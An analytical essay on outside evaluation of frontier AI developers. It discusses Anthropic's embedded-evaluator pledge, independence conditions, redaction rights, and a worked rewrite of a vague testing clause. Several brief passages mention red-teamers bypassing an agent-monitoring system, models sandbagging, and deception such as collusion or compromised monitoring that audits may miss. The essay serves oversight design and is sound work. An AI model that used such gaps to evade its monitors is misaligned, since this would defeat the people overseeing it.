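"Employee-like" is the weak term in the pledge, because someone in payroll and someone who trains models are both employees but can see very different things. The pledge doesn't specify which of them the evaluator should resemble, or to whom the evaluator reports an incident. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) had noted in January that there was no common framework for describing evaluators' access, and proposed a taxonomy.

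"Ongoing" access also doesn't require keeping the same evaluators. Anthropic could replace METR with a more agreeable team and still be giving outside evaluators ongoing access.

Other chief executives supported the idea within days. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, cites social media posts by Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. The letter describes the posts as the companies' "call for" embedding outside organisations. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published twelve days later, says the companies have "committed" to it. A company can call for an industry practice without promising to adopt it. Amodei did both, in separate sentences of his pledge. Microsoft is also not among the accord's six signatories, so it has not made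 even that promise to hire an auditor.

### Five minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organisations. It published its letter on 18 September with more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. Employees of METR and of SecureBio, another evaluator, signed too. All of them signed in a personal capacity. They set five minimum conditions:

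1. Evaluators should be "meaningfully independent", keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest. At a minimum, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluating organisation, have "other significant commercial business" with it, or give it any payment or reward that depends on its findings.
2. A company should embed several organisations, each with relevant technical expertise, to cover a range of priority risks. It should let them share where they disagree with one another and with its employees.
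3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, their findings, their access and the terms of the evaluation. The company should limit non-disclosure agreements, let evaluators communicate promptly and without a filter with its board, and allow them to publish both findings and evidence. It may redact material only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety.
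4. The company should not retaliate against evaluators for choosing reasonable methods, discovering information or reaching unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need reasonable protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding they can count on after a critical report.
5. Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of the company's own "highly privileged employees". This means the same relevant systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments, and candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff. Exceptions should protect the data of customers and other third parties.

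The fifth condition clarifies "employee-like" by specifying which employees it means, the company's own risk assessors. If they can open the company's training records and the evaluators can't, the company has broken the condition. The condition doesn't depend on a list of systems, so it still applies when the company builds new tools. However, a company that tells its own risk team very little can tell outsiders equally little without breaking the condition.

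The first condition mixes firm and loose wording. Anyone with the contract can check whether a payment depends on the findings. But the letter doesn't define "significant", and a company could "mitigate" a conflict in many ways, some of them weak. The payment rule would forbid a bonus for a clean report but allow a flat fee that the company can decline to renew. The fourth condition addresses that problem by calling for funding that continues after unfavorable findings, though it doesn't specify who should provide it.

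The letter does not commit any company to anything, and every condition in it uses "should". The signatories want others to standardise, codify and enforce such terms. They also think embedding should add to, not replace, public transparency and wider access for researchers.

### Anthropic's arrangement, condition by condition

Anthropic published its own account, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), on 15 October. It announced that the company had begun to give a METR team employee-like access, was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic said that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It would therefore show the information to outsiders and have them share "evidence and reasoned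 conclusions" with the public.

Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes their access to tools and systems as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. The letter's signatories wanted access equal to such a team's, without the qualifier "nearly".

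Supplying the equipment makes sense for security as well as convenience, because evaluators with deep access are attractive targets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

Anthropic defines independence differently from the letter. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. The ban on equity is firmer than anything in the letter's list of minimums, which would treat an evaluator's shares only as a potential conflict to disclose and mitigate. But dependence is narrower than "other significant commercial business", as the case of Accenture shows.

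| What the letter's signatories want | What Anthropic has arranged | Does it meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| No ownership or control by an AI company | METR, its first embedded team, is a nonprofit | Yes, for METR |
| No other significant business | Accenture has a commercial partnership with Anthropic | Yes for METR, on a literal reading; probably not for Accenture |
| Several expert organisations | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Yes |
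| Findings and evidence published, with narrow redactions | METR publishes its conclusions; Anthropic can redact | Partly |
| Funding that survives a critical report | Anthropic pays Accenture itself | Not for Accenture |
| Access equal to that of senior risk staff | Access nearly equal to that of the risk team | Nearly |

### Does Accenture pass?

Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership on 18 September, the day the Forum published its letter. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes work led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. The work includes evaluating and red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation.

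Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, and in December 2025 it and Anthropic announced a multi-year commercial partnership that included training about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. That interest seems significant, because a damaging report on Claude could make Accenture's clients hesitate to buy the services it builds around the model.

A defender could reply that Accenture is far too big for Anthropic to buy its opinion. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. Accenture therefore isn't financially dependent on Anthropic in any ordinary sense and appears to meet that part of Anthropic's definition.

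The letter's signatories were worried instead that a harsh report could end an evaluator's other work involving the company. Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluator earns $20 million a year from evaluating a company and $200 million from other work involving it. If such a report ends the relationship, the evaluator loses $220 million a year, eleven times what it earns from the evaluation. Managers whose budgets depend on that money will care about losing it, even if the loss hardly shows in the firm's accounts.

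Another defence would be that the "evaluation organization" is Faculty, not Accenture, and that Faculty does no other business with Anthropic. The letter doesn't define the term, so this reading is possible, but it would make the rule nearly useless because any consultancy could put its evaluators in a subsidiary.

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better than paying its evaluator directly. The company also acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. This candour counts in Anthropic's favour, but it doesn't give Accenture funding that would continue after a critical report.

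METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can pay its staff without Anthropic's help. But AI companies let it use their models for free, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Free use isn't "commercial business", and the letter bans rewards only if they depend on the findings. METR therefore meets the letter's conditions if they are read literally, although a company could still make a critical evaluator's work more expensive by withdrawing free use.

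### Conclusions without a veto, evidence with one

Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. The French news report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) treated this as the main news in the October announcement. The lack of a veto is a real change from the terms of METR's earlier review of Anthropic's Risk Report, published five days after the announcement, under which the company could have blocked publication.

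Anthropic can still remove information. For the review that METR published on 5 November, it had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, which is much broader than the letter's list of permitted reasons. If evaluators found an internal message in which a manager admitted to skipping a safety check to save time, they could quote it under the letter's third condition, because it isn't intellectual property or customer data and publishing it would endanger nobody. Anthropic could remove the same message under the November terms.

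METR's right to disclose redactions is a partial remedy. It is part of the approach to risk assessment that METR published on 14 October, a day before Anthropic's update. In the invented case, Anthropic could remove the message, but METR could disclose that it had been removed. Readers would then know that important evidence existed but couldn't judge it for themselves.

Some of Anthropic's heavy redactions in November might pass the letter's test, because information about the pace of a company's research could be a critical interest in intellectual property. The letter doesn't make clear how much "critical" excludes.

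In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that evidence matters more than verdicts at this stage. She considers talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark. If outsiders publish judgements without the evidence behind them, other researchers can't use their work to develop better standards.

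Apollo's *Principles* starts from the opposite position. Under its design, developers make safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or falsify and report on publicly. The two positions are closer than they look. How well Apollo's design works depends on the claim. An evaluator with employee-like access could refute "Our monitoring covers every internal use of this model" by finding one use that it doesn't cover. There is no comparable test for "This model would never try to escape our control", so a verdict on it would rest on the evaluator's judgement, and readers would need the evidence to know how far to trust the verdict.

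Anthropic's promise that evaluators will share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" would satisfy Cotra if the emphasis were on evidence. But the phrase doesn't specify how much evidence, so a conclusion with one supporting table would meet it.

### Who can end the arrangement

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. He also considers METR too small for the job and not meaningfully independent. In October, the law professor Evelyn Aswad asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight at all.

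The power to withdraw access can influence an evaluator even if the company never uses it. Suppose a company decides once a year whether to renew an evaluator's access. An evaluator on good terms has a 90% chance of renewal each time, and one that has published a damaging report has a 50% chance. If $p$ is the chance of renewal, the evaluator can expect $p/(1-p)$ further years of access. Publishing the report therefore reduces the expected access from nine years to one. The company can create this incentive without threatening anyone or changing a fee, so a rule against payments that depend on findings wouldn't prevent it.

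The evidence so far is mildly reassuring. Three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access, METR published its doubts about the company's view of the automated-research threshold. But METR and Anthropic agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, so the case doesn't show how either would behave after a damaging finding.

Little in Anthropic's October text would stop the company from changing course. "We've started to give" access describes what Anthropic has already done, so the statement would remain true even if the company ended the arrangement next spring. If the six evaluators had no such access, the statement would be false, and California's ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk might apply. Amodei's essay makes a promise about the future with the word "ongoing", but the company could keep that promise with a different evaluator. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible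 Scaling Policy, which took effect in July, before the pledge, doesn't promise model access to any outsider. The White House accord would still oblige Anthropic to have an outside auditor, but the auditor would not have to be METR or have the same access.

### Friends, former colleagues and donors

The letter's firm rules on independence cover who owns an organisation, who does business with it and who pays it. Personal ties fall under the looser duty to "disclose and mitigate". Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties would often have to step aside, for instance after living with or dating someone at the company under audit.

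Anthropic already has a stricter rule for the outside reviewers that its policy sometimes requires for Risk Reports. They can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic could apply the same rule to embedded evaluators, who will spend far more time with its staff and may well become friends with them.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes the Forum itself, arguing in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that its members are closely tied to the AI industry and to the charities that fund AI safety work. He notes, for example, that Page Hedley, who signed the letter and runs the standards group Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later worked for a philanthropic adviser. Rajiv Dattani, who also signed, sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator.

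People involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1, the Forum's longer standard for independent evaluations. The letter offers it as an example of suitable terms and lists METR and SecureBio among its early adopters. Bak-Coleman read it and was not persuaded. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, lists these gaps:

- Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.
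- An evaluator must disclose that a competitor owns part of it, but the standard doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling it.
- It is lenient about family, friends and colleagues.
- It can't deal with the hope of future access.
- Donors to an evaluator may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Bak-Coleman gives the hypothetical example of a man who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, who still works there, and founds an evaluation group. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the group. During an evaluation, the sister offers the founder a far better-paid job, and the founder writes a favourable report. Bak-Coleman objects that the standard would let such an evaluation pass as independent.

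Some of these gaps are harder to close than others. People who know how frontier models are trained have often learned it at the companies that train them, so a ban on all past employment would exclude many of the most capable evaluators. Anthropic lists expertise beside independence for this reason. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has also said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. But a rule against discussing jobs with a company while evaluating it would exclude nobody, and neither would a rule that donors must disclose their stakes, though some donors might prefer to give elsewhere.

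### OpenAI, Google and the others

OpenAI had published principles for third-party assessments by the end of September, and Apollo's *Principles* cite them as an example of companies following up on their statements. Huo (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence.

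OpenAI has also let outsiders examine its internal controls. In work published on 22 October, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent three weeks trying to bypass the system that monitors OpenAI's agents for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done a similar three-week test at Anthropic in March. Such visits are too short to count as "ongoing" access, but they let outsiders examine systems that a tester with only the finished model would never see.

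Google and Meta had already given more access than their written promises required. In a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, they joined Anthropic and OpenAI in giving METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR reported that, except where its text noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The pilot showed, six months before Amodei's pledge, that all four companies could give an outsider this kind of access. The White House accord they later signed doesn't oblige them to do it again.

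## What the texts have in common, and how a clause can be rewritten

Most of the promises made since 2023 don't mention access, so a developer can keep them whether it opens its records to outsiders or offers only its public product. The table compares nine texts on the six questions. "Answered" means the wording gives a specific answer, even if hard cases remain. "Partly" means the wording addresses the question but leaves a key term undefined or omits part of the answer.

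| Text | Who tests | Which version | When, how long | What access | Who decides if it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code, 2023 | Partly | Silent | Partly | Silent | Silent | Partly |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Partly | Silent | Partly | Silent | Silent | Partly |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Partly | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Partly |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Partly | Silent | Silent | Silent | Answered | Silent |
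| EU code, 2025 | Answered | Partly | Partly | Partly | Answered | Answered |
| California and New York laws | Partly | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Partly |
| Anthropic's framework, 2026, on evaluations | Partly | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Partly |
| White House accord, 2026, with its December timetable | Partly | Silent | Partly | Silent | Answered | Partly |
| Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators, 2026 | Partly | Partly | Answered | Partly | Answered | Partly |

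All nine texts address who does the testing, but eight of them rely on a label such as "independent" or "third-party" that they don't define. Seven are silent on both the version and the access, which largely determine what a tester can find. Only the EU code and Anthropic's pledge address every question. (A specific answer isn't always a strict one. OpenAI's framework answers the question of who decides by giving the decision to OpenAI.)

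OpenAI's embedded evaluations show how much the access column matters. On 16 November 2026 the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners and finds it plausible that the agreements fulfil the White House accord, as OpenAI claims. But he thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman pledged on 12 September. Both judgements can be right, because the accord has no wording on access.

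### One sentence, rewritten in six steps

Take an invented promise that resembles several of the real ones: "Models will be tested by independent experts, as appropriate." A company can keep it by doing nothing. Two repairs cost almost nothing. The passive verb hides who must arrange the testing, and the bare plural "models" would let a company test two out of ten. So the sentence becomes:

> We will have independent experts test each new model, as appropriate.

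The first real addition is a definition of independence.

> Independent experts have no financial interest in any AI developer, have not worked for one in the past two years except as outside testers, and are not discussing a job with one. No AI developer owns part of their organisation or does other business with it.

This stops a company from describing its consultancy partner, or someone it is about to hire, as independent. Narrower definitions have allowed such cases. The question in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, is whether evaluators "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman reports that one evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and that the recorded answer was still "No". He contrasts this with the scientific journal PNAS, which counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

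The sentence about ownership also covers competitors. AEF-1 only requires an evaluator to disclose any stakes that competitors hold in it. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which is now assessing OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

The price of this definition is a smaller pool of testers, since it excludes people who have just left an AI company.

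Next comes the version.

> They will test the version we intend to release, with the same settings and tools, and will test it again if we train it further.

Under this clause, a company can no longer show testers an early version and release a different one. The clause includes the settings because of what *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls configuration drift. The same model can become riskier if its developer relaxes a filter, rewrites the model's standing instructions or gives it a new tool. However, the company must stop improving the model while outsiders test it, or pay for another round. The clause also doesn't cover models that the company uses only internally, which may be riskier than the one it releases.

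Then the clause needs a minimum period.

> They will have at least 20 working days, ending at least five working days before release.

That excludes one-day tests, tests after launch, and reports that arrive on the morning of launch. It could delay a release by five weeks if the company has no other work to do in that time. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a limited audit lasting several weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000. A company with six releases a year would pay $1.8 million to $3.6 million, and for a leading developer the delay would probably cost more than the fees.

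The fourth addition is a list of what testers can use.

> They may switch off the safety filters, read the model's written reasoning, use a version we have not trained to refuse requests, and see whatever our own risk assessors saw.

Giving testers only the public product would now breach the clause. The Future of Life Institute (2026) cites academic work which found that outside evaluators can typically only send prompts and read answers, and argues that this weakens their evaluations and other people's confidence in the findings. The last item on the list adapts a condition from the evaluators' open letter and keeps the list from going out of date as companies build new tools. The main drawback is the security risk, because a thief could do a lot of harm with a version that never refuses.

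So far, though, every addition applies only if the company decides that testing is appropriate. The additions make testing slower and more expensive, and the company can still skip it at no cost, so a company that stopped here might test less than it did under the original sentence. The fifth step deletes "as appropriate" and names someone to decide.

> We will skip this testing only if our board's safety committee decides to and publishes its reasons before the release.

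Now testing is the default, and a company can't skip it because nobody arranged it or because a product manager was in a hurry. The committee can still skip it for a bad reason, but the directors must put their names to a decision that could look terrible after an accident, and the company's lawyers will worry about liability. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as in financial auditing.

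The last step is publication.

> On the day of release, we will publish the testers' names, the dates of their tests and the access they had. The testers may publish their findings 30 days later. Before they do, we will remove only trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker.

This prevents a company from commissioning three tests and announcing only the most flattering one. But the company loses control over bad news, and there will be arguments about what counts as a trade secret.

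The rewritten clause is about 190 words long, up from nine, and it still doesn't require the company to act on what the testers find. Apollo Research warned in September that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. The rewritten clause covers access and time. To give the findings weight, the company would have to make a separate promise about which results stop a release.

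### Four ways to build in flexibility

A drafter who thinks the rewritten clause is too rigid could make testing the default and list the exceptions, rather than go back to "as appropriate". The EU code does this, with two exceptions. The board committee could then skip testing only for a reason on the list, such as an urgent fix for a security flaw that attackers are already exploiting. For this to work, the drafters have to foresee the good reasons for skipping testing, and the list has to be closed.

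Under "comply or explain", a company can depart from a provision for any reason if it publishes the reason. British listed companies have followed their corporate governance code on this basis since the 1990s, and the board provision in the rewritten clause works the same way. The usual weakness is that a stock explanation, such as "We judged outside testing unnecessary for this model", is enough to comply. Drafters can make stock explanations harder to use by requiring the company to state what evidence it relied on and what would have changed its decision.

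In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) proposes a public taxonomy that would help with this. She points out that companies take positions on what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose these as decisions. The taxonomy would make the choices visible without dictating them. If every company had to answer under the same headings, a stock answer would look inadequate next to a rival's detailed one.

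Drafters can also refer to an outside standard, for example by promising that all external testing "will meet AEF-1". This keeps the clause short and makes different companies' promises comparable, but the company also takes on the standard's gaps. A promise to meet the standard "as amended" keeps up with the science, but others could make it looser or stricter without the company's agreement. A promise to meet the December 2025 version avoids that problem but becomes outdated.

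Who writes the standard also matters. Transluce's *Governance* page lists AEF-1 as part of Transluce's work and notes that Transluce, itself an evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum. So evaluators wrote the rules on when evaluators count as independent. The EU may produce an alternative. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, the Commission's AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal in July and suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence. A company could then promise to use only evaluators above a certain score.

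The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now either evaluate their own models or choose the outsiders who do. But a weak standard could make matters worse by giving poor work an approved label. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

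### Graded levels of assurance

The remaining method is to define several levels of scrutiny and have a company promise one of them. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust. The table lists the levels, each of which builds on the access and methods of the one before.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
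|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months, at least | Several years for the lead auditor | Continuous |
| Access to systems | Prompts and answers from several versions, with the model's reasoning and word probabilities; filters on or off | Some internals of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use; all safeguards removable | Full internals of all models; training data; detailed logs and computing accounts | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; inspection of training data, weights and deployments |
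| Access to the organisation | Written statements, organisation chart, list of key staff | Safety documents, decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | Any system, process or decision; all relevant staff; internal messages about safety | Full access for several independently chosen teams; inspections at short notice |
| Methods | Auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities; limited red-teaming; document review and key interviews | Repeating some of the company's tests; extensive red-teaming; checks for deliberate underperformance and that the tested model is the deployed one | Automated monitoring of models and computing use; research on model internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks, including destructive tests of samples; bounties for whistleblowers; attacks on the verification system itself |
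| Can detect | Abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic safeguard failures | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked results; basic security failures | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; material misstatements; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and selective disclosure |
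| Can't detect | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as collusion or compromised monitoring or hardware | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
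| Who audits | One organisation or a small team, with standard conflict-of-interest disclosures | Accredited organisations with varied income, disclosed terms and cooling-off periods | Several accredited auditors whom the company doesn't pay; an oversight body can inspect the audit | Accredited lead auditors and subcontractors, probably with government involvement |
| Rough cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
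| Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Achievable at once | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The researchers give an example of what an auditor could conclude at each level. After three weeks at AAL-1, the auditor might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor could confirm that the company's own evaluations give the same results when outsiders repeat them, and that staff followed the release procedure. An AAL-3 auditor could rule out undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. An AAL-4 auditor could tell whether a company had obeyed agreed restrictions, even if the company was trying to cheat. The researchers have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

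Higher levels also guard against what the researchers call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the whole. An auditor might examine the best-behaved model and miss a riskier one used internally. The public product might be secure while the model's weights sit on a poorly protected server. Two components that are safe separately can be dangerous together, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat carries out the same work in small steps in an automated system.

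The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. If a signatory of the White House accord wrote "AAL-2" into its auditor's contract, that would settle much of what the accord leaves open on access, duration and independence, though not all of it, because many of the entries describe only what is typical.

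Each level also combines several requirements that a company can meet separately. A company might pay an evaluator, give it access as deep as AAL-3 for three weeks, and then advertise that access. This wouldn't be an AAL-3 audit under the proposal, because the lead auditor must stay for years and someone other than the company must pay. Accenture's evaluation work for Anthropic couldn't qualify either, however much access Accenture has.

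The proposal doesn't specify who picks the level for each company. It also makes access proportional to how risky people believed the systems were before the audit, which repeats the circularity in the G7's "commensurate". A law or code that assigned levels by a company's size or computing power would avoid that.

### The case for loose wording

Lawyers distinguish rules, whose content is fixed before anyone acts ("20 working days"), from standards, whose content is fixed afterwards ("adequate time"). Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever later judges what they did.

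It follows that a rule is worth writing if people will apply it often. Suppose a rule costs $R$ to write and $r$ each time someone applies it, while a standard costs $S$ and $s$. The rule is cheaper overall once the number of uses exceeds

$$n = \frac{R - S}{s - r}.$$

If a precise testing clause cost \$500,000 to negotiate and \$5,000 to apply to each release, and a loose one cost \$50,000 and \$20,000 (all invented figures), the precise clause would pay for itself after 30 releases. Twenty signatories of a shared code, each releasing three models a year, would reach that number in six months. A single company with its own framework, releasing models at the same rate, would need ten years, and its clause would be out of date long before then. Cost is therefore a decent excuse for loose wording in one company's framework but a poor one in the G7 code or the Seoul commitments. A single company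 can avoid most of the drafting cost, though, by copying a clause from a shared text.

Kaplow's analysis also assumes that someone eventually decides what a standard requires. A court can rule on what "adequate time" meant, and the next company can learn from the ruling. Nobody has the authority to interpret the Seoul commitments in this way, so "as appropriate" is no more definite now than it was in 2024. The EU code's "adequate" is easier to defend because the Commission can rule on it.

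Kaplow separates this question of timing from the question of detail. A flat rule of 20 days will be too long for some models and too short for others, but drafters can fix that without making the rule vaguer. They can write a more detailed rule, such as 10 days for a model whose scores have barely moved and 40 for one with new abilities.

#### "The right mix depends on context"

The industry's best argument is that different kinds of outside assessment need different terms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) makes it on behalf of an association whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It describes three functions that outsiders can serve:

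- Confirmation means checking the company's own work, by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or examining how it reasoned from the results to a conclusion.
- Robustness means testing the model with the outsiders' own methods, including attempts to break its safeguards.
- Supplementation means lending the company expertise or staff that it lacks, for example in biosecurity.

The Forum says the right mix depends on how close the model is to a dangerous threshold, how the company will deploy it, what expertise the company has and which risks are a concern. Targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any threshold, while a model near or past one might also benefit from robustness testing.

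A single period and a single access list in the rewritten clause will suit some kinds of external assessment badly. A review of methods is most useful early, while the company can still change its tests, and the reviewers mainly need documents. People who try to break the safeguards need a version of the model with the safeguards on, while people measuring its underlying abilities may need one with limited safety training.

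But the argument supports only varying the terms with the kind of assessment, and a clause can specify different terms for each kind. It doesn't support letting the company choose the kind, since the company itself estimates closeness to a threshold. The Forum also defines outsiders loosely. Its report allows the company's own staff to take part in open-ended robustness assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original tests.

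In a compromise based on the Forum's categories, outsiders could repeat a few of the company's tests before every release, starting with the results closest to a threshold. If their results were clearly worse, a full robustness assessment would follow. Every model would then get some outside testing, though most would get only a little. The Forum doesn't propose making this compulsory. This approach would also miss some cases, because outsiders who repeat a weak test will get the same reassuring result as the company.

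The Forum adds that there are no technical standards for evaluating frontier models, so assessors' results are inconsistent and hard to compare. For that reason, the rewritten clause doesn't prescribe particular tests. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to choose their own methods and criteria. The Forum's view on which version to test is close to the critics'. It finds open-ended testing most valuable on models that represent what the company will release or has released, so that the findings aren't "development artifacts".

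#### Too few evaluators, and too much to steal

The Forum also warns that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. Suppose six developers each release five models a year, and outsiders test every model for the four risks that the EU code makes compulsory. That would take 120 evaluations a year. A team that spends 20 working days on each can do about 12 a year, so the industry would need about ten teams, and more if releases bunch together. Ten specialist teams would be hard to find at short notice, but companies this size could pay for them within a year or two. Evaluators also have more reason to hire if companies firmly promise testing, because they can't tell from "as appropriate" how much work is coming.

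Strict independence is hard to require when few people are qualified to do the testing. If a definition excludes most of them, companies will have to rely on the exception for failed searches, and the clause will produce less testing than a moderate one would. Brundage and colleagues suggest that smaller organisations form consortia or work as subcontractors, so no single auditor needs every kind of expertise. They also require less of auditors at AAL-1, where standard disclosures are enough, than at AAL-3.

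Security is a more serious objection to deep access. The Forum wants assessors to receive only the information they need, and to show beforehand that they can protect it. A small nonprofit with a copy of a model that never refuses would be an obvious target for thieves. Brundage and colleagues accept the danger and propose controlling where and how auditors work. Auditors can use monitored company devices or come to the company's premises. In mergers, companies already use "clean teams", who see a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

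They also want the testing environment to protect the auditor from the company. If the company could watch the tests, it could train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. For now, working on the premises is the safer choice, and a company that cites security should have to explain why even that is too risky. "Minimum necessary" is itself a qualifier, so a clause that uses it needs to specify who decides what is necessary. Brundage and colleagues suggest quick, independent mediation for such disputes.

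#### Companies might not sign

The last argument for loose wording is that companies can refuse to sign a strict text, as Meta did with the EU code. Suppose ten developers would sign "as appropriate" and only six would sign the rewritten clause. The strict clause is still better on testing alone, because it would commit six developers to testing and the loose one would commit none. Some of the ten would have tested anyway, but they are probably among the six.

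The comparison changes if the clause is part of a larger agreement. The four companies that refuse to sign might also drop promises to publish a framework or report incidents, and they might be the developers that most need watching. Drafters can limit this loss by letting companies accept parts of a text separately, as the EU code allowed xAI to do. They can also set graded levels, since a company that would refuse AAL-2 might accept AAL-1 and move up later.

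A law removes companies' option of refusing. But if it enforces whatever companies write in their own frameworks, it gives them a reason to make those frameworks vaguer. The legislature can avoid this by writing the testing clause itself.
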